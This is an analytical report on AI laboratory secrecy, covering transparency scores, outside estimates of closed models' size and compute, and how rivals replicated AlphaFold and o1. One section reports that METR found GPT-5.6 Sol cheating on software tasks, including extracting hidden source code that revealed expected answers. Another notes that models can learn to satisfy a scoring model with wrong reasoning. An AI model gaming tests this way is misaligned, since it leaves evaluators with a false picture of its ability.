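| Risks | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Safeguards in the model | 80 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute for their final training run or the cost of building their model. Five of the thirteen companies gave the size of their training data. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about training compute for the models that probably required the most.

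Scores for capabilities were low even though twelve of the thirteen companies published test results for their flagship model at its release. The exception was Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Publishing results earns only one of the four points in this category. Two companies, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Rivals therefore cannot check much of the published testing.

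### Why laboratories withhold what they do

Economists have studied a similar problem in other industries. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) examined about 800,000 scientific publications by American companies from 1980 to 2015. It used patent citations to trace who benefited from the research, since research cited in a company's patents has probably helped that company make inventions. Companies produced more research when they used it themselves and less when rivals used it.

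This fits Google's history well, since a competitor had built ChatGPT on a Google invention just before Dean's announcement. But Arora, Belenzon and Sheer use publications to measure how much research a company does, so their finding is mainly that spillovers discourage research. The leading AI companies have continued to spend heavily on research while publishing less of it, and a paper count can't distinguish that from doing less research.

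If commercial advantage is the main motive, laboratories should hide whatever would help a competitor build a similar model and publish whatever helps sell their own. This is close to what they do. They publish high test scores, which attract customers and investors without revealing how to achieve them. The papers that DeepMind reportedly blocked because Gemini compared badly are even stronger evidence of a commercial motive. Such a comparison need not contain any method that a rival could copy or a criminal could misuse, so publishing it would mainly have embarrassed Google.

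Fear of misuse explains less of the pattern. It is a good reason to keep weights closed and to withhold instructions for doing something dangerous, but not to hide how many chips a company used or what it paid, since those details would be of little help to someone who wants to misuse a model. In the index, OpenAI and Anthropic both satisfied 60% of the items on risks and none of those on compute.

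A broader version of the safety argument is that technical details would help careless or hostile developers build powerful models sooner. OpenAI may have meant this in the GPT-4 report. It would justify hiding almost the same details as commercial secrecy does, so readers cannot tell from the omissions alone which motive was stronger. Sutskever's ranking is more direct evidence, at least for OpenAI in 2023.

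Lawsuits give companies a separate reason to be vague about data. Anthropic settled one copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion, and Wan and colleagues think that such litigation discourages disclosure. But laboratories also hide parameter counts and compute figures, which infringe nobody's copyright. Nor does copyright easily explain secrecy about licensed data, which the owners have agreed to supply. Only IBM named its licensed sources, and the others seem more likely to have kept quiet because their contracts were confidential or because they wanted to keep competitors away from good suppliers. OpenAI was already vague about its book collections in the GPT-3 paper, well before authors began to sue AI companies over training data.

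Wan and colleagues emphasize the choices of individual companies more. IBM scored 95 and satisfied all 34 items on what went into its model, while Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none of them, so market conditions evidently do not force a company to be secretive. But the companies at the top of the index also had less to lose. IBM said its model cost about $10 million in total and Writer said its own cost $7–8 million, far less than a frontier system, so their disclosures would hardly have shown rivals how to build one. Both also sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know what a model contains before they rely on it. Their openness is therefore consistent with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google being secretive for commercial reasons.

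### Developers that still publish their methods

Several Chinese developers began to publish more. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave nearly all the kinds of detail that OpenAI had withheld about GPT-4, except a detailed account of the data. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Applying the 6ND rule to the 37 billion parameters gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. The report also stated that training took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. This excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments.

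Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a similar report on its Kimi K2 model in July 2025. According to the report, the model had about one trillion parameters, with 32 billion used for each token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. These figures imply about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Moonshot also described the changes to its training procedure that kept the run stable. Rivals could use these details directly, whereas OpenAI had published nothing comparable since GPT-3.

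This openness is selective. DeepSeek satisfied three-quarters of the index's items on the model itself and almost half of those on compute, but a fifth or less of those on data and on risks. Alibaba received the same result as DeepSeek on 88 of the 100 items. OpenAI and Anthropic do roughly the opposite, publishing long accounts of risks and safeguards but almost nothing about how they build their models. A competitor who wants to build a model will learn more from DeepSeek, even though OpenAI has a slightly higher transparency score.

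Developers behind the leaders may have less to protect, and a good technical report can bring them users, recruits and prestige. If so, they might become more secretive as they catch up. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Alibaba, which had published the weights of Qwen 3 in 2025, kept its new release in November closed, while Baidu's was open-weight. Neither release shows whether Chinese developers still describe their methods as fully as DeepSeek and Moonshot did, because a company can publish weights without a technical report, as Meta did with Llama 4.

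## What can outsiders still infer about a closed model?

Readers could calculate GPT-3's training compute from its published parameter and token counts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish these counts for their closed models, so outsiders estimate a model's size from its price, its speed and what it has memorised. These estimates are often uncertain by a factor of three or more in either direction. Outsiders also estimate a company's computing power from satellite images, permits and financial accounts. Capability is easier to measure because anyone can test a model that is on sale, but the result can depend heavily on how the tester scores the model's answers.

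### Estimating size from price and speed

Customers can see how fast a closed model writes and what it costs. To produce a token, the developer's chips have to read the model's parameters from memory and calculate with them, so a larger model is slower and more expensive to run on the same hardware. An analyst who assumes a type of chip can use this to estimate how many parameters the model has. Suppose a group of chips can read 24 trillion bytes a second and the model writes at most 120 tokens a second for one user. The chips then read 200 billion bytes per token, so the model has 200 billion parameters if each takes one byte.

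Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the uncertainty of size estimates based on price and speed at a factor of two or more, because outsiders do not know how many bytes each parameter takes up, the generation of chips, the software, or how many requests the chips process together. For example, a model that stores each parameter in half a byte could be twice as large as one that uses a full byte and still run at the same speed. Outsiders do not know the company's profit margin either. Many recent models also have a mixture-of-experts design, in which the chips use only a few groups of parameters ("experts") for each token. Price and speed then mostly reflect these active parameters, and the total may be many times larger.

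In 2024, researchers used OpenAI's paid interface to recover the exact width of the internal layers of some of its closed models. Width alone does not determine a model's size, since two models of the same width can have different numbers of layers.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, estimates a closed model's size by asking it about obscure facts. A model cannot deduce the year a minor museum opened, as it might the answer to a mathematics problem, so it must have stored the year to answer reliably. Storing it takes about nine bits if the plausible range is 500 years. Earlier experiments by other researchers suggest that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of such knowledge per parameter, so the number of obscure facts it can recall gives a minimum size.

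Li published the method in April 2026 and has since revised it. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, many of them about the founding years of institutions or the work of little-known computer scientists. After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li compared the scores of 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line:

A = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ N

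A is the share of correct answers, averaged over the seven levels, and N is the number of parameters in billions. The 0.242 is calculated from Li's published estimates. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). To estimate a closed model's size, Li uses the same line and works backward from the model's score. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which implies 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three.

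Ordinary benchmarks would be less useful than tests of obscure facts for estimating a model's size, because models of a given size keep getting better at them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Li found that scores at a fixed size rose by about two points a month. A rival who compared a new model's score with those of older models would therefore overestimate its size. Li found no clear improvement at a fixed size on obscure facts.

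Refusals can make a model look much smaller than it is. Because the scale is logarithmic, a model that refuses just 5% of the questions, when it could have answered them correctly, will appear half its real size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, only 51.1%, which would imply that the newer model is about 22 times smaller. But Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions at one of the harder levels, compared with 15% for the older model, so Li thinks refusals explain most of the gap. Li treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

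For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict scores better (R² = 0.67) than active parameters do (R² = 0.41), presumably because facts are spread across all the experts. A rival can therefore learn something about how much such a model stores, but little about how much computing it needs per token.

The estimates for the largest models have also changed a great deal. In the first version, Li put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking “Incompressible Knowledge Probes”* and found two main faults. First, Li deducted marks for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative score for a level to zero, contrary to what the paper claimed. Small models guess more often, so this raised their scores, flattened the line relating score to model size, and inflated the size estimates for the most capable models. Second, 131 questions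 were flagged as ambiguous or wrong. After Sturb and LawrenceC corrected both faults, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion, which is outside the original interval of a factor of three either way.

Sturb and LawrenceC do not claim that 1.5 trillion is right. In a reply to them, Li listed ten versions of the analysis, with estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper no longer deducts marks for wrong answers. One of the ten versions also made no deduction but gave 7.6 trillion, so the estimate depends on more than the scoring rule.

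Choosing the version that best fits the open models would not solve this. Sturb and LawrenceC found a milder penalty that fitted those models even better than Li's original rule, but it gave sizes for closed models that seemed too low to them. Li also had only two reference points at a trillion parameters or more, so estimates for the largest closed models depend on extrapolation. The published interval of about threefold either way covers the scatter among open models but not the choice of penalty or the extrapolation, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

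Rivals can also compare the wrong answers that models give. Li takes frequent matches as a sign that two models share parameters or a common ancestor. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both got a rare fact wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, whereas the median for models from different companies was zero. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 matched less than 10% of the time, which suggests that OpenAI trained a new model or heavily changed the old one. These comparisons each used 7 to 71 questions, and outsiders cannot check them for closed models.

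### Estimating size from famous texts

Ivica Nikolić of the National University of Singapore infers a model's size from how well it remembers texts that almost every developer's training data should include, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution (*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, 2026). If all models have seen these texts about equally often, differences in how well they remember them should depend mainly on size. Nikolić could not inspect the training data to check this assumption, but he found that models largely agreed on which of 37 famous texts were easiest to continue. They agreed much less about four obscure ones.

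Nikolić shows a model between 4 and 24 words from a text and asks for the next word, using about 123,000 prompts per model. He combines the results into a single index, z, chosen to capture as much as possible of the difference between models. For 19 open-weight dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, he fitted this formula, with N in billions:

N = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

When he left out each of these models in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. He therefore halves the estimate to get a cautious lower bound. He gets a second lower bound by checking whether the unknown model remembers the texts significantly better than each dense model of known size, and he reports the higher of the two. The largest dense models in his set have 405 billion parameters, so the second bound cannot exceed that.

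Nikolić's bound never exceeded the true size of the 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models tested, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of that size, so a rival can't multiply the bound by a standard factor to get the real number. The table compares his bounds for four closed models with the estimates in Li's revised paper.

| Model | Li's estimate (90% interval) | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
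| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (0.5–5.1 trillion) | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion (240 billion–2.5 trillion) | 405 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (0.3–3.4 trillion) | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (0.7–6.9 trillion) | 111 billion |

The two methods are consistent here. Nikolić's bound rules out the lowest part of Li's interval for Sonnet 4.6, but it adds almost nothing for the OpenAI models.

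Nikolić suggests that OpenAI may have stopped making its models larger, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have the same bound. This argument is weak, because in his own tests four open-weight models with 397 billion to 1 trillion parameters also received a bound of exactly 111 billion. The three OpenAI models could therefore easily differ in size by a factor of two or more.

The method also requires the tester to turn off a model's reasoning, since a model that reasons before it answers could do better than it would from memory alone. This requirement ruled out Google's Gemini Pro models and OpenAI's o-series. Training a model not to reproduce famous texts, perhaps for copyright reasons, could also make it look smaller than it is.

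### Estimating computing power from satellites, permits and accounts

AI companies can keep a parameter count secret much more easily than a data centre, which may use as much electricity as a small city. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers estimate the computing power of such sites. They find them through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then count the cooling units outside the buildings. The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the units can remove, and therefore roughly how much power the computers use. From this, Epoch works out the number of chips:

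chips = computer power / (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 allows for the other equipment each chip needs. For example, Epoch compared six estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts and settled on about 147 megawatts in total for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. If computers use 105 megawatts of this and each chip is rated at 1.2 kilowatts (an illustrative figure), each building holds about 50,000 chips. The more than 100,000 chips that OpenAI says it used to train GPT-6 Astra would then fill about two buildings.

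Permits provide a useful check on outside estimates of a data centre's capacity. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the generators' number and capacity. Epoch counted seven cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

Epoch AI expects its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time, although manufacturers' specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two either way. Epoch's expectation may be slightly optimistic, since it adjusted its cooling model using some of the same data it uses to check the model. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch's researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated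 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which they recognised as unrealistic.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits are easier to find, but the method also works on countries that disclose less. In November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest site. Rivals of Chinese companies can therefore roughly gauge the hardware gap without the companies' help.

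Better-funded rivals can buy further analysis. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. But expert trackers can disagree. *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch expected Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

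A rival who knows a site's capacity may still not know who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often under secret terms. Epoch AI also points out that developers may use a data centre for experiments, training or serving customers. Satellite images are therefore better for judging how large a company's next training run could be than for measuring the compute behind a particular model. Buildings under construction and permit applications can reveal capacity two or three years ahead, if the company keeps to its plans.

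Company accounts show how much computing power a developer can afford. Epoch AI assumes in its cost model that each gigawatt costs about $38 billion, so $10 billion would pay for roughly 260 megawatts. In June 2026, it calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. In August, it concluded from a study of Anthropic that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth.

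A company that sells shares to the public has to publish a prospectus with audited accounts, so Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 gave its rivals another source of information. But the totals in such accounts combine the cost of experiments, failed runs, final training runs and serving customers. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run accounted for only about a quarter of the project's total compute cost, and outsiders don't know the share for current models.

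### How the errors combine

To estimate training compute with the 6ND rule, a rival needs both the model's size and the amount of training data. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the best estimates are 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, each uncertain by a factor of 3 either way. The rule gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the two errors are independent, they will sometimes cancel, so the combined factor is smaller than 3 × 3:

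exp(√[(ln 3)² + (ln 3)²]) = 3^√2 ≈ 4.7

The compute could then be anywhere from about 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of leading models grows about fivefold a year, so a factor of 4.7 is roughly one year of growth. The rival could not tell whether the model used a typical amount of compute for its year or for the year before.

Treating errors in model size and amount of data as independent can understate the error in estimated training compute. A rival who knows nothing about the data might assume 20 tokens per parameter, following DeepMind's advice. Any error in the size then counts twice, so a factor of 3 in size becomes a factor of 9 in compute, or about 16 months of growth. A rival would also rarely know the amount of data to within a factor of 3, since the European Union's disclosure form has no upper limit for its largest category.

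The error can be much larger for mixture-of-experts models, because their training compute depends on active parameters, which Li's questions and Nikolić's texts do not reveal. If DeepSeek had published only the total parameter count for DeepSeek-V3, a rival who applied the rule to it would have overestimated the training compute by a factor of 18. For Moonshot's Kimi K2, the factor would have been about 31.

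Estimates based on hardware avoid this problem:

compute = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of capacity used

Suppose a company trained a model on the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing up to about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 30-day run at 30% of capacity would use about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a 180-day run at 50% would use about ten times as much. A rival who knew the exact number of chips would still need to find out how long the run lasted.

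### How far capability scores depend on the tester

On some of the hardest tests, a model's score depends on choices that don't change the model itself. METR, for example, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

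| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an estimate of 11.3 hours put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An estimate of 270 hours would have put it far ahead of both. METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, probably underestimates the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success treats finding a flaw in the test as evidence of being able to do the work. Excluding the cases of cheating removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

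METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust, but it still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. This approach is sensible when a measurement fails, but it would work badly if a model really had jumped ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview did on Anthropic's index.

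OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol without the usual safeguards and access to the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says OpenAI's review dealt with confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public material.

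The software around a model can affect its score as much as the scoring rule does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same private games. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own memory management features, which preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations.

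The choice of software made more difference than how much reasoning the testers allowed. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features, well above its best score without them. The 99.9% run with the features cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run without them. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

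A rival who wants to compare models from different companies should use the standard score, because ARC Prize tests them all under the same conditions. A rival who wants to know what OpenAI's customers can do with Astra will learn more from the higher score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW itself, mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The lower figure came from the standard software, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's improvement over Sol is still very large, but much of the reported gap came from the change of software.

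### What missing publications can reveal

A group's silence can be evidence. In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for responses to his research on nuclear fission. He found none, and noticed that leading physicists abroad had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on an atomic bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project. He was right about the American work, but he could not tell from the missing papers how far it had progressed.

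How much a rival can learn from silence depends on how likely the silence would be without a secret project:

odds after = odds before × P(silence if there is a secret project) / P(silence if there is none)

Physicists had been publishing freely on fission, so when they suddenly stopped, their silence was hard to explain without a secret project. Suppose the chance of silence was 90% with a secret project and 10% without one. Noticing the silence would then multiply the odds of a secret project by nine. A frontier laboratory in 2026 withholds most details of its methods whether or not it has found anything important. If the chance of silence were 95% with an important finding and 90% without one, noticing it would hardly change the odds of such a finding.

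A group's silence on a single subject could be more informative, particularly if it still publishes on others. If DeepMind's researchers suddenly stopped writing about a technique they had often discussed, a rival might suspect it had become valuable. But DeepMind reportedly holds papers back for other reasons too, so the technique might equally have failed, or a paper about it might be late.

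## What happens when rivals know a result but not the method?

DeepMind and OpenAI have sometimes announced a result while withholding part or all of the method. Three well-documented cases are AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's programs for predicting protein structures, and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The companies withheld something different each time, but in all three cases outsiders built a working counterpart within four to six months. They did this by trying several designs, and some of the most popular guesses about o1 were wrong.

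### AlphaFold 2: results and an outline

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In CASP, a contest held every two years, researchers predict the shapes of proteins whose structures are not yet public. On 30 November 2020, the organisers announced that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had won by a wide margin. DeepMind later reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) for protein backbones, against 2.8 for the next best method.

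At the contest's conference, DeepMind presented only an outline of how AlphaFold 2 worked. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five features that DeepMind disclosed. The program started from the raw sequences of related proteins, whereas earlier programs had used statistics calculated from them. It used attention to relate distant parts of the protein chain, and it passed information back and forth between a track for the sequence and a track for the distances between parts of the chain. Another network then refined the positions of the atoms directly, and DeepMind trained all the parts of the program together.

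Baek worked in David Baker's group at the University of Washington, whose own program had come second to AlphaFold 2. The group tried different combinations of the five ideas and, without a published method, had to test many ways of passing information between the parts. A two-track version clearly beat the group's old program. The group then added a third track for three-dimensional coordinates. In the resulting program, RoseTTAFold, all three tracks exchanged information throughout, so its design differed from that of AlphaFold 2, which worked on coordinates only after it had finished with the other two tracks.

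RoseTTAFold entered a continuous public test on 15 May 2021, five and a half months after DeepMind's win. Over the next five weeks it did better than every other server in the test on 69 medium and hard proteins. DeepMind published its full paper and code on 15 July, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

RoseTTAFold was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2. The developers of ColabFold, a free tool that runs both programs, later put the gap at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 in TM-score. This score measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, and its maximum is 1. Secrecy may explain only part of the gap. Baek and colleagues also mention that limited computer memory restricted the size of their models, and that DeepMind had reported using several GPUs for days on a single prediction. RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one GPU for a smaller protein, after an hour and a half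 of searching databases.

### AlphaFold 3: a method without the code

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, including drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, described the method in detail in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 but withheld the code and the trained weights. Other researchers could use the program only through a website, which limited the number of predictions per day and offered only a short list of small molecules. More than 1,000 people signed an open letter of protest. DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use on 11 November and gave the weights to academics who applied for them.

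By then, outsiders had built their own versions. Baidu released HelixFold3 in August, and Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 on 9 September, four months after the paper. Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 succeeded in 77% of cases on PoseBusters, a test of whether a program places a small molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. The test has about 430 cases, so the one-point difference could easily be chance. On 17 November, a team at MIT released Boltz-1, which it described as similarly accurate and which companies could use freely.

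The developers ran the comparisons themselves, and a tie on one test does not guarantee a tie on others. Still, their programs came much closer to the original than RoseTTAFold had. The developers knew which design to build, so withholding the code mainly added to their engineering time. DeepMind's restrictions also gave drug companies a good reason to want an alternative.

### o1: scores without a method

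OpenAI announced o1 and released a preview version on 12 September 2024. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on its first try, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12%. OpenAI also published two charts showing that accuracy rose steadily with compute, one for compute used in training and one for compute used to answer, but neither gave the actual amounts.

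OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but did not say what it had rewarded or how. It also hid the model's reasoning from users and showed them only a summary, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Rivals had a result to match, a general approach and evidence that more compute would help.

Many researchers guessed that o1 depended on process reward models, tree search, or both. A process reward model scores each step of another model's argument, so that the other model gets credit for good reasoning as well as for a correct answer. Process reward models were a reasonable guess, because OpenAI had published promising research on them in 2023. In tree search, a program explores several possible next steps and spends more effort on the ones that look best. DeepMind had used it in AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go.

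Outside teams soon built systems on these ideas. OpenR, an academic project from October 2024, used process rewards, and Marco-o1, which a team at Alibaba released in November, used tree search. In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) proposed reproducing o1 by starting with a suitable model, designing rewards that give it frequent guidance, using search to produce good solutions, and having the model learn from those solutions. The paper treated existing open projects as parts or variants of this plan.

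### What DeepSeek did

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024, ten weeks after o1, and the full model, DeepSeek-R1, on 20 January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method than most outsiders had expected. DeepSeek started with its existing language model, DeepSeek-V3, and gave it mathematics, programming and logic problems with answers that a computer could check. The model earned a reward for a correct answer and another for setting out its reasoning in the required format, but DeepSeek did not score the individual steps.

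For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. DeepSeek compared the reward for each answer, r, with the average for the group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then made answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. For example, ignoring the reward for format, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model learns nothing from a problem when all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

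Training raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% over about 10,400 steps. Its answers also became longer, and it began to check and correct its own work without being given examples. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek fixed this in R1 by adding several thousand readable examples and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for the version of o1 then on sale, a difference of less than one problem.

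DeepSeek had tried both popular guesses, scoring each reasoning step and tree search, early in the project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step of general reasoning or to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. The model in training can also learn to write whatever the scoring model rates highly, even when the reasoning is wrong. Tree search failed partly because it needs another model to judge which unfinished answers are promising, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough one.

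Moonshot published its Kimi k1.5 model on the same day as R1, and also reported strong results without tree search or process rewards. Neither result proves that OpenAI built o1 this way, but Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The guesses that o1 needed tree search and process rewards were therefore probably wrong, but the techniques could still be useful. In January 2025, Microsoft researchers used both to get a small model to solve 53% of the AIME problems.

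The money spent on wrong guesses is hard to estimate. Guo and colleagues put the cost of training R1 at about $294,000 on top of the base model, but this excludes failed approaches. The lost time is easier to see. *Scaling of Search and Learning* still centred on search and frequent rewards more than three months after o1 appeared. About a month later, DeepSeek showed that neither was necessary.

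### Why a demonstration helps so much

A demonstration can turn a project that looks like a waste of money into a good investment. Suppose a rival can think of five ways to build a system that would be worth $100 million to it. Each way costs $10 million to try, and at most one will work. Before anyone has succeeded, the rival thinks there is only a 20% chance that any of them will work. Each attempt then has a 4% chance of success and is worth $4 million on average, so the rival does not start.

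Once a competitor has shown that the system is possible, the rival will need three attempts on average if the right approach is among the five. It can then expect to spend $30 million and come out $70 million ahead. If the competitor also publishes the method, the rival needs only one attempt and saves $20 million. In this example, the method is valuable, but the demonstration makes the project worthwhile. Similarly, publicity seems to have accelerated the spread of GPT-3 more than the technical details did.

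A rich company can also pay to try all five approaches at once, so not knowing the method may raise its costs without delaying it much. Partial disclosures reduce the number of approaches to try. The Baker group learned from DeepMind's outline which ideas to combine, and OpenAI's mention of reinforcement learning ruled out many other explanations for o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* treats replication as one of the main ways for developers with less computing power to keep up, since the companies with the most compute have made many of the most important discoveries, including reasoning models.

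| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shown | 30 November 2020 | 8 May 2024 | 12 September 2024 |
| Disclosed at first | Results and an outline | Results and the method | Results and the general approach |
| Withheld | Details and code | Code and weights | Training method and reasoning text |
| Outside counterpart | RoseTTAFold | Chai-1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Time taken | 5½ months | 4 months | 4 months |
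| Accuracy | Clearly lower | About equal on one test | About equal in mathematics |

DeepSeek matched o1, whose method was secret, in about the time Chai Discovery took with a full description to work from. This suggests that secrecy about the method was not the main obstacle, because otherwise o1 should have taken the longest to match. But DeepSeek already had a strong base model and far more computing power than a university group, and the method turned out to be simple. The differences between the three rivals may matter more than what each of them knew.

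### Model outputs as a substitute for a paper

A rival can also learn from a closed model through distillation, which means training another model on the closed model's answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that the word originally meant only training a new model to match the probabilities that an existing one assigns to each possible output. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but doing this to a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

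DeepSeek's own experiments show how well distillation can work. DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model by reinforcement learning and another on answers written by R1. The copy trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 47.0% for the other. Its training used about 800,000 examples, far fewer than a developer needs to train a language model from scratch. The examples included R1's full reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden in o1.

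In a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. On 23 February, Anthropic made allegations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). On 8 September, three US agencies named those companies and three more, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The table gives the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic has attributed to each developer. The figures cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable.

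| Developer | Reported in February 2026 | Reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | No figure | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No figure | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | No figure | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

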